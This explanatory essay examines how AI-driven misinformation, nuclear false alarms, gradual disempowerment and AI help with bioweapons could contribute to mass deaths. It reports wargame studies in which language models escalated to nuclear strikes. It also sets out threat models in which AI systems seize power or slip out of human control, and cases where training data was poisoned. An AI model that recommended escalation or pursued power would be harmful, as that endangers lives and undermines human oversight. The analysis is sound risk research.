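Generative AI therefore seems to add least where the danger of mass killing is greatest. A government planning a massacre already has radio stations, soldiers and staff, as Myanmar's army did. AI could make more difference to a small group that wants to provoke someone else's armed forces, because the group would need only one convincing lie at the right moment. Nuclear forces are the extreme case, since the weapons and the hostility already exist and there may be only minutes to correct a false warning.

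## Could false information start a nuclear war?

False information could start a nuclear war, although it never has. Such a war would be a mixed route, since a state would launch missiles in response to a false warning, and it could kill millions of people within hours. Nuclear-armed states have built checks that have stopped every known false alarm from starting a war, though in 1983 a lot depended on one officer's judgement.

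### From a warning to a launch

The American procedure is the best known. Satellites can detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within about a minute of launch. If the missile is real, radars on the ground pick it up some minutes later. Officers compare the two sources and report how confident they are. If the threat looks serious, the president joins an emergency call, hears the options and decides. He proves his identity with a code, and launch crews check that the order is authentic before they act. Land-based missiles can leave within minutes of the order, and nobody can call them back.

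A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. Detecting the launch, briefing the president and sending orders take up part of that time, leaving the president perhaps six to ten minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs about having six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen. Missiles between India and Pakistan could arrive within several minutes, but analysts believe both countries keep many warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which would slow a hasty response.

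These short deadlines apply only to a leader who wants to launch before the enemy's missiles land. A country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can wait and still retaliate, so its leader doesn't have to act on a doubtful warning.

| Step | How false information could get in | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A faulty sensor, test data or a hacked feed | A second kind of sensor |
| Assessment | Forged intelligence that makes an unclear signal look like an attack | Officers who compare sources and ask whether an attack makes sense |
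| Leader's decision | A mistaken briefing, or a forged call from a rival or ally | Advisers, hotlines and the option of waiting |
| Launch | A forged order | Secret codes, and a rule that at least two people must act |

The third check is the weakest in the American system. Advisers can argue with the president, but the law doesn't require anyone else to agree.

### What stopped the real false alarms

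On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile, then four more. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and waited for other evidence instead of reporting the warning to his superiors as a real attack. He later explained that he didn't fully trust the new system and that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. Ground radars never detected any missiles. His superiors might have reached the same conclusion, so we can't say he alone prevented a war.

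On 25 January 1995, a Norwegian rocket launched to study the northern lights looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia before the launch, but the message hadn't reached the crews. Officers activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin would use to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the incident was.

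The Hawaii alert of 13 January 2018 fooled the public but not the armed forces. During a drill, an employee of the state's emergency agency sent phones a warning of an incoming missile, with the words "this is not a drill". The military quickly established that there was no missile, but a correction took 38 minutes to reach people's phones, and the governor's correction on Twitter was delayed because he did not know his password.

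This record is less reassuring than it looks. If each of ten serious alarms had carried a 26% chance of causing a launch, there would still have been a 5% chance of no launches. We would also be less likely to be here to discuss the record if one of the alarms had caused a launch.

### A minister answers a fake story

In December 2016, a website called AWD News published a made-up story that Israel had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if Pakistan sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too", as quoted by NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats. The story was a poor forgery. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn noted that the headline attributed the threat to Israel's defence minister, while the first paragraph attributed it to a former one.

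Israel's defence ministry called the story false, and Asif deleted the tweet. Pakistani officials criticised him for not consulting anyone before posting it, according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*. An analyst at the security company FireEye later linked AWD News to an Iranian influence operation, The Express Tribune reported.

Asif couldn't launch a missile by himself, and the two countries were not in a military crisis, so a quick denial was enough. But the case shows that a senior official of a nuclear state can believe a crude fake made without AI.

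### Forgeries in the India–Pakistan fighting

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. On 7 May, India struck nine targets on the Pakistani side, according to South Asian Voices, and the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft.

Within about a day of the first strikes, a deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* explained that the forger had combined real footage of a news conference with invented content. Nighat Dad, who runs a Pakistani digital rights group, told reporters that the lip movements were "nearly perfect" and that only the dialect and some mispronounced Urdu words gave it away (RNZ, 2025). The video reached prime-time television debates before anyone debunked it, and another deepfake showed Pakistan's prime minister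 conceding defeat, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*.

Many of the falsehoods concerned attacks that hadn't happened. South Asian Voices describes a student in Delhi who panicked when television channels reported a Pakistani strike on her home town. It also describes false footage of an Indian naval attack on Karachi that frightened people there. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) found that false claims on X received millions of views. Another rumour was that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear site at Kirana Hills. India denied attacking it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation.

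The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) concludes that the false content "fed into real-world escalation" by shaping public opinion and diplomacy. That may be right, since public anger makes it harder for leaders to stop fighting. But India decided to attack after a real massacre, before most of these forgeries existed, and nobody has shown publicly that either government ordered a strike because of one. The fighting ended within days despite the forgeries.

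Both governments were secretive about their losses and gave conflicting figures for aircraft. This helped the forgers, because people had no trusted numbers to compare the fakes with. Dawn later debunked a deepfake in which India's army chief admitted losing six jets and 250 soldiers. Asif was defence minister again by this time, and when CNN asked him for evidence that Pakistan had shot down Indian jets, he said it was all over social media.

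### The case that AI raises the risk

In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) argued that America's nuclear warning systems aren't ready for AI. Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarises her concern as the combination of automated warning and convincing forgeries when a leader has to decide. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Stanford researcher Herbert Lin has described three hypothetical crises in which AI distorts leaders' perceptions, contaminates intelligence or confuses the signals that nuclear states send each other.

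AI could also make mistakes inside the warning system. Software that sorts sensor data might speed up assessment and give a leader more time. But it can't be trained on real nuclear attacks, so nobody can be sure how it would treat something unusual, such as a research rocket or strange sunlight. Petrov had good reason to distrust his system, but officers may find it hard to overrule one that is nearly always right.

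An article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026) goes further and claims that synthetic content often influences early assessments more than traditional intelligence does. The false alarms above don't support this. In 1979, officers checked the warning on their screens against satellites and radars, and in 1983 Petrov doubted the satellites and waited for other evidence. No forged video is known to have come close to causing a launch.

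### Why sensors and secure channels help

The strongest argument against these fears is that governments detect missile attacks with satellites and radar, not social media. A deepfake can't produce the exhaust heat or radar echoes that these systems detect, and a forged launch order would need the right codes.

The chance of two warning systems giving a false alarm together depends heavily on whether their sensors are independent. Suppose each system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on a given day. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days. If whatever causes a false alarm in the first has a 10% chance of causing one in the second, both will be wrong about once in ten thousand days, which is a hundred times as often. AI software that combines both feeds could create this kind of shared error, even if the sensors stay separate.

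Forgeries can also matter without touching a sensor, because they change how people interpret an alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this clear:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × how much likelier the alarm is in a real attack

Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times more likely to sound during a real attack than otherwise. On a quiet day, a leader might put the chance of an attack at one in a million, so the alarm would raise it only to about 0.1%. In a crisis full of forged speeches and false reports of atrocities, the same leader might start at 1%, and the same alarm would raise the chance to about 91%. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why the reply about sensors is incomplete, since a false alarm and a campaign of forgeries could be dangerous together even if neither would be dangerous alone.

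Secure channels protect a message from outsiders, but they don't stop the sender from lying. In October 2022, Russia's defence minister called several Western counterparts and claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The Western governments rejected the claim, and international inspectors found no sign of such work. Official contacts carried the false claim, but they also let governments answer it quickly.

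The counterargument about sensors is strongest for the United States and Russia. Pakistan and North Korea have no satellites that warn of missile launches, so they have fewer ways to check a rumour. Witze points out in *How to avoid nuclear war in an era of AI and misinformation* that deterrence now involves more than two countries.

### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In each simulation, one model ran all eight countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated to some degree, even in a scenario that began peacefully. Nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21% of the actions of the four models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm,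 compared with about 7% for GPT-4-Base, which had no such training. GPT-4-Base once justified an attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now obsolete, and the researchers called their work a proof of concept.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported more alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military forces, in 95% of the games. No model made a concession, and opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost them all, but it became far more aggressive when a deadline meant certain defeat.

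Full nuclear war happened three times in the study, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option and a rule about random accidents turned it into full war, although some of Payne's footnotes describe full war as GPT-5.2's own choice. That accident rule is the part of the study closest to a false warning. The software sometimes replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model about the mistake, so its opponent had to guess whether the action was deliberate.

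Payne's rules help explain the violence. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that always held back would probably lose, and escalating would kill no real people. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to what the same models would recommend under other rules.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got very different figures in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which asked eight models single multiple-choice questions. The models chose nuclear use in under 2% of their answers about escalation and nuclear threats in 8–22%. Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games that included nuclear use, while the benchmark counts individual answers. Payne's games had two players and about 16 turns, so each game involved roughly 31 choices. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly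 half the games would include it.

The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where a nuclear strike always won and the victim couldn't retaliate. In an evenly balanced version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English but 17% in Japanese. Five of the models launched in nearly every run, whatever the language.

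These games are weak evidence of how governments would act. Real leaders have advisers and rival sources of information, and they and their families could die in a war they start. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have also said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The games are better evidence of the advice a tired official might get from a model. That advice might include a nuclear threat, and it might change if the official asked again.

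### How many people would die

Even a limited nuclear war would probably pass the threshold of a million deaths if it hit cities. In 2019, researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between Russia and NATO and estimated 34 million deaths and 57 million injuries within a few hours, not counting fallout or famine.

Famine could kill many more people. Burning cities would produce soot, and if enough of it rose into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, it would block sunlight and cool the Earth for years. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated the effect on food in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*.

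| War | Weapons used | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller war | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger war | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

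For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The last column assumes that international trade in food stops, that farmers don't switch to hardier crops, and that half the grain now fed to animals goes to people. Researchers at ALLFED, an organisation that plans for such famines, argue that continued trade and emergency foods could save a large share of these people. But the estimate is optimistic in assuming that each country shares out its food to keep as many people as possible alive.

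The amount of soot is the most disputed assumption. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cool the climate much. Robock and others replied that Reisner's team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn. A dense city might burn very differently, but nobody can test this by experiment. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at nearly every step from the fires to the harvest.

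The direct deaths depend on how many weapons hit cities, not on soot. A false warning might lead to one launch at a military base, after which both sides realise the mistake and stop. Deaths would reach the numbers in the table only if the two sides kept firing, either because they still believed the false warning or because they were now responding to a real explosion.

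## Could a slow loss of shared facts end in catastrophe?

Some philosophers and AI researchers worry that people might gradually lose reliable ways of finding out what is true, until their society can't cope with a crisis. This could contribute to a catastrophe, but in every detailed version of the argument, something else has to kill people or make the loss permanent, such as a cyberattack, a war or an economy that no longer needs people. There is also less evidence that AI is already eroding shared facts than the amount of worry suggests.

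### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024) gives the best-known version in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She calls the usual picture the *decisive* hypothesis, in which an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her example is an imaginary AI that takes over the world's factories and power grids because its only goal is to make paperclips.

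Her *accumulative* hypothesis has four steps:

1. AI causes many separate harms, such as fraud, job losses and convincing forgeries, none of which could end civilisation alone.
2. These harms wear down society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb a shock and recover.
3. They also feed one another, so together they do more damage than they would separately.
4. A shock arrives that a healthy society would have survived. The weakened society collapses and never recovers.

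Decisive and accumulative risks differ in how the damage happens as well as in speed. In a decisive risk, a single system that can reach almost everything causes the damage, and nothing slows it down. In an accumulative risk, many systems with different owners each damage one area, such as banking or the news, and the damage spreads because these areas depend on each other. Society recovers from some of the setbacks but grows weaker over the years.

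An invented calculation shows why lost resilience could matter so much. Suppose a severe shock has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, and a healthy society has a 1% chance of collapsing when one does. The chance of collapse over 50 years is:

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.01)^50 ≈ 2.5%

If the society becomes fragile enough that each shock has a 10% chance of causing collapse, its chance of collapsing within 50 years rises to about 22%, even though shocks are no more frequent. Kasirzadeh doesn't offer numbers like these, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much AI has changed them.

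### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040 forgeries and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and even a message from a friend may be fake. Criminals break into household devices, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% hold more than 70% of the world's wealth.

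Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them so divided that efforts to restore order falter. Errors in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This collapse starts with a cyberattack, which is a physical route, and the blackouts and wars would presumably kill far more people than the false information. Without the forgeries, there would still be blackouts on three continents and mass unemployment, though governments would have a better chance of restoring order.

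The scenario is weakest in its last step, from collapse to permanent catastrophe. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent loss. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Covid is also an awkward example, because world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021.

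### How harms could make one another worse

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) looks more closely at how the harms would interact. A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales assumes a fairly familiar near future, in which many governments and companies share power, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI pursues a goal without limit. His argument therefore doesn't require a superintelligent system at the start.

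Some harms worsen others directly. For example, hackers might steal the knowledge needed to make a weapon. But Bales is more concerned that AI could reduce society's capacity to deal with any problem. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality provoke unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated attacks and accidents use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals.
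- Rich people buy private healthcare and security, so they have less reason to fix what is going wrong.
- Disinformation leaves people too ignorant or divided to agree on what the problem is.

In a hypothetical case, a small group uses AI to make a pathogen. Poorer people can't afford to stay at home, and years of resentment have made some of them receptive to claims that the outbreak is a hoax. The disease spreads further, the poor lose more, and the next false story has a bigger audience.

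Bales sees three ways a weakened society could end in existential catastrophe, though he calls all of them speculative. A small elite might take power and keep it, people might hand control to competing AI systems that nobody can steer, or an AI might seize power because society is too weak to stop it.

Bales also deliberately leaves out most reasons for optimism. He acknowledges that AI might help defenders more than hackers, and that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms, but he concentrates on what could go wrong, as NASA does when it plans a mission. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but we can't use it to estimate how likely they are.

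### When institutions stop needing people

False information matters even less to the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper claims that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received around 60% of its output for over a century.

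If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose to competitors that replace them. As wages fall, people have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what those people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters, just as some oil-rich states can ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. Automated soldiers might also obey orders to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers sometimes refuse to do.

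Trying to fix one problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job, those people can afford food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Even a well-informed population could end up in either version of this future. In the milder one, people stay prosperous but decide less and less. In the extreme one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

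In Kulveit and colleagues' account, false information plays a role mainly through culture. They suggest that AI could discover more compelling conspiracy theories faster than people learn to resist them. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one without human believers. Their closest example, which did little harm, is Sydney, an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Stories about Sydney became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company.

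| Argument | Part played by false information | What else it needs | If false information disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario | Divides people and obstructs recovery | A cyberattack, economic collapse and wars | The shock would still come, but recovery would be likelier |
| Bales's polycrisis | Prevents agreement on a response | Other AI harms, then a lasting loss of control | Three of the four ways to lose capacity would remain |
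| Gradual disempowerment | Makes resistance harder to organise | AI that replaces most human work | The argument would hardly change |

None of these researchers claims that a society can collapse purely because its members disagree about facts. False information would be essential to such a claim.

### The liar's dividend

AI can damage shared facts by making real evidence easier to deny. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the *liar's dividend*. Once people know convincing forgeries exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can say it is fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court, where a commander filmed giving an unlawful order could say someone had cloned his voice. The claim could help him even if the judges don't believe it, presumably because the prosecution would have to spend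 time proving the recording is real.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability:

liar's dividend = 1 − probability that the recording is genuine, given what the audience knows

Suppose 100 damaging recordings of politicians appear, and 90 are genuine. With nothing else to go on, the audience should give each a 10% chance of being fake. Now suppose 72 of the genuine ones carry a digital signature that proves their origin, so nobody can plausibly deny them. That leaves 28 unsigned recordings, 18 genuine and 10 fake, and the chance that any one of these is fake rises to 10 in 28, or about 36%. Signatures would therefore protect most of the genuine recordings but make it harder to believe a recording from a witness whose phone can't sign it.

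In experiments, the liar's dividend is real but limited. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who saw reports of real political scandals followed by various responses from the politician. Calling the story fake won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but did little when it was shown on video. It also worked better than apologising or staying silent, and it didn't reduce general trust in the media. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI-generated video, so video may be easier to deny now.

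People don't always believe someone who dismisses a recording as AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions in Sudan after a public figure called Ardol tweeted that a recording was AI-generated, arguing that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate. Most people rejected this, partly because the recording contained inside jokes and local jargon that they thought AI couldn't produce. That reason will weaken as models improve. Others judged him by his bad reputation, a method that doesn't depend on the technology.

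### Doubt about every source

People may also respond to forgeries by trusting everything less. In a 2020 study, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 British people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video was more likely to leave them uncertain than to deceive them, and those who felt uncertain had less trust in news on social media.

Warnings about false information can have a similar effect. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe false stories, but also less likely to believe true ones. A badly designed campaign against disinformation or constant warnings about AI swarms could therefore add to the problem.

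### Relying on a few AI systems

If most people get their facts from the same few AI systems, one error can mislead millions at once, and they may have no independent source to check it against. This dependence was still limited in 2025. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism found that 7% of the people it surveyed used a chatbot for news each week, as did 15% of those under 25.

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from four AI assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. Newer models may well do better.

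Shared AI systems could also help people agree. Two neighbours who read rival newspapers might get the same correct answer from the same chatbot. The danger is greatest when one company or government controls the answers, or when someone has planted falsehoods in the training data, as the pro-Kremlin Pravda network seems to be trying to do.

### Slower decisions in an emergency

The most direct way a loss of trust can cause mass death is by slowing decisions. Nobody seems to have measured well how much AI-generated falsehoods delay emergency responses, so the nearest evidence comes from Covid.

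In a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and territories. Places where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections, while official scores for pandemic preparedness predicted very little. They estimated that there might have been about 13% fewer infections worldwide if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40% fewer with at least its level of trust between people. Both estimates assume that trust caused the difference, but countries with high trust are unusual in many other ways.

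The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If 13% fewer infections had meant 13% fewer deaths, about 1.9 million of those people would have lived. This is only an illustration, and AI-generated forgeries had almost nothing to do with those deaths. But it suggests that low trust, by making a pandemic worse, could contribute to a million deaths without any collapse.

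### Has trust fallen because of AI?

Most of the decline in trust happened before generative AI. In 1976, 72% of Americans told Gallup they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media. The figure was 34% in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and 28% in 2025, so about 86% of the fall came before chatbots were popular. Trust in the federal government fell from 77% in 1964 to 36% in 1974, during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal.

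Trust also hasn't fallen everywhere. In the Reuters Institute's surveys of more than 40 countries, the share of people who said they trusted most news most of the time stayed at 40% from 2023 to 2025. In 2025 it was 67% in Finland and 22% in Greece, though people in both countries can use the same chatbots. National politics and the quality of the press probably explain much more of that gap than AI does.

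Older kinds of AI may deserve some blame, because software has been choosing what people see on social media for well over a decade. In 2023, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed nearly 500 studies and found that digital media use was associated with lower political trust and more polarisation, but also with more political participation. Lower trust isn't always a loss, because people who stop believing a government that lies about a war are better informed than before.

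### Do societies adapt?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe feedback that makes things worse but ignore feedback that could slow the decline. People in their scenarios mostly watch while society breaks down. But people who feel threatened by a technology organise against it, as Hollywood's writers did in 2023 when they went on strike and demanded rules on AI.

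This criticism is slightly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain at length why resistance might fail. Jedlička also doesn't think resistance makes everyone safe. He suggests that people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced could form hostile camps, and that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the technology exists.

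A German experiment gives some direct evidence of adaptation. Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and colleagues worked with the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to show randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. These readers then trusted news less, including the newspaper. But they visited its website 2.5% more often in the following days, and five months later they were less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions. People seem to value a fairly reliable source more when reliable sources are scarce. These readers already used a good newspaper, though, and someone without one might stop following the news.

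Societies also take time to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues compare adaptation to developing "antibodies", which societies did slowly and painfully for spam and social media addiction. If AI keeps producing new kinds of deception faster than people learn to recognise the old ones, people might never catch up.

### Would anyone notice in time?

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive powerful AI. Progress might hit a technical barrier, people might ban further development, the systems might turn out to have compatible goals, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They think a serious accident is more likely to lead to a ban than careful reflection is.

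In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh used Kasirzadeh's distinction to question this. An accumulative risk may produce no useful accident until it is too late. Her example is the financial system, where banks reduced their cash reserves over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early problems didn't lead to stricter rules, and the whole system became fragile. Central banks now use stress tests to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop ways to measure how vulnerable societies are to AI.

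She also doubts that the precautionary principle would help. Roughly, the principle is to avoid any policy with a large enough chance of very serious harm. But each decision to use AI adds very little risk. If 1,000 decisions each carry an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe, none looks alarming alone, but together they carry a chance of about 9.5%. The principle doesn't specify whether a politician should judge each decision separately or all 1,000 together.

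In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem, and add that a European ban would achieve little if America and China carried on. They think the principle still works in theory, because each year of AI development makes the next harder to prevent, so this year's decision should count some of the later risk too. They also argue that the total must at some point cross whatever limit the principle sets, even if nobody can tell when.

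They also point out that the speed of a disaster doesn't determine its outcome. AI systems could gather power slowly and then kill everyone at once, while a sudden nuclear war could leave survivors in lasting poverty. They say their model already covers slow risks because it considers very long periods.

The reply seems right in theory, but Vredenburgh's practical worry remains, because a regulator can't enforce a limit that nobody can measure. Surveys can track trust, but a whole society has no measurable equivalent of a bank's cash reserves.

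### What would make the decline permanent?

Societies have recovered from severe losses of shared facts. West Germany had a free press within a few years of the Nazi dictatorship, though only after a military defeat. The Soviet state controlled the news for about seventy years, yet newspapers were openly criticising it before it fell. Beliefs can also drift only so far from reality, because false ones can have visible consequences, such as the collapse of a bridge whose inspection report was forged.

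Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove the reason brutal governments eventually fail. Even these governments have needed people to grow food, collect taxes and guard prisons, so they could never ignore them completely. A government with automated factories and police might not depend on people in this way.

Cappelen and colleagues describe a more ordinary obstacle: AI becomes harder to remove as more of the economy relies on it. They know of few cases where worries about jobs led to a lasting ban on automation. The Luddites fought against textile machines in nineteenth-century England and lost. New Jersey's ban on drivers pumping their own petrol has lasted, but it applies only in that state.

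A permanent loss would also have to be global, or nearly so, because a country that kept its courts, newspapers and elections working could help others recover. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions differ so much. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that military and economic competition pushes every country to automate, even those that would prefer not to.

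False information could help a government reach this position by dividing the people who might have stopped it. But once automated police and soldiers keep it in power, its citizens could know exactly what happened and still be unable to reverse it.

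## How far does AI help people make biological or chemical weapons?

Almost all AI company leaders name a new pathogen when reporters ask them in private which AI risk worries them most, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which calls the scenario plausible but not likely. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the signatories of an open letter calling for more safeguards against AI-derived biological weapons.

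The evidence is mixed. AI models now answer questions about laboratory virology better than most specialists. But in the largest trial so far, beginners with access to mid-2025 models were no more likely to complete the main steps in making a virus than beginners with only the internet. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

### Why one release can be enough

A pathogen copies itself inside the people it infects, and they carry it to others. After the first infections, the attacker doesn't have to do anything more and can't call the pathogen back. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that pathogens often spread before anyone detects them.

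Suppose each infected person infects two others within five days, and 1% of infections are fatal. After 26 rounds, or a little over four months, one case leads to about 100 million infections and about a million deaths. If doctors take three weeks longer to notice the disease, there will be roughly 16 times as many new cases by then. But if each person infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. Most pathogens spread too poorly between people to cause a pandemic, so an attacker can't count on this growth.

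Covid-19 took longer to kill a million people, partly because people stayed at home and governments closed schools and borders. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome by 11 January, and the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. By late September, countries had recorded a million deaths. Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December, almost eleven months after the genome was published. The WHO estimates that there were 14.9 million excess deaths in the first two years.

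A pandemic kills much more slowly than a nuclear war, but it can kill a million people within a year. Governments had months to respond to Covid, yet the vaccines arrived after the first million deaths.

Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so the attacker has to make enough of the chemical to reach every victim, and then deliver it. In 1984, about 40 tonnes of toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal, next to crowded neighbourhoods, and killed several thousand people. A chemical attack that killed a million would therefore probably need factories and repeated deliveries, which only a state is likely to manage. AI might help a small group carry out a terrible chemical attack, but not easily one on that scale.

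### Six barriers before release

An attacker who wants to start an epidemic has to get past several barriers, and AI doesn't help equally with all of them.

| Barrier | What makes it hard | Could AI lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Very few people want to kill strangers with a disease | Perhaps slightly, if an easier plan tempts more people |
| Knowledge | The relevant research is scattered and technical | Yes, this is where models are strongest |
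| Materials | Buying supplies and equipment can attract attention | Partly, by helping with plans, though sellers can still refuse |
| Laboratory skill | Living material dies, changes or becomes contaminated | Disputed |
| Testing | The attacker must find out whether the product works without getting caught or infected | Partly, through computer predictions that still need experiments |
| Release | Enough people must catch the disease for it to keep spreading | Possibly, though researchers have tested this less |

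Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put rough numbers on some of these barriers to forecast AI-enabled epidemics. He guessed that about 20% of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could make a virus, compared with 1% of other science and engineering graduates and 0.1% of other people. In his model, lack of intent rules out far more people than lack of skill. Even among the biologists, only about 0.3 in a million would try in a given year. In his scenario with more capable AI, the less specialised groups are twice as likely to try. These figures are judgements, and the six experts and five forecasters who reviewed his work were also very uncertain.

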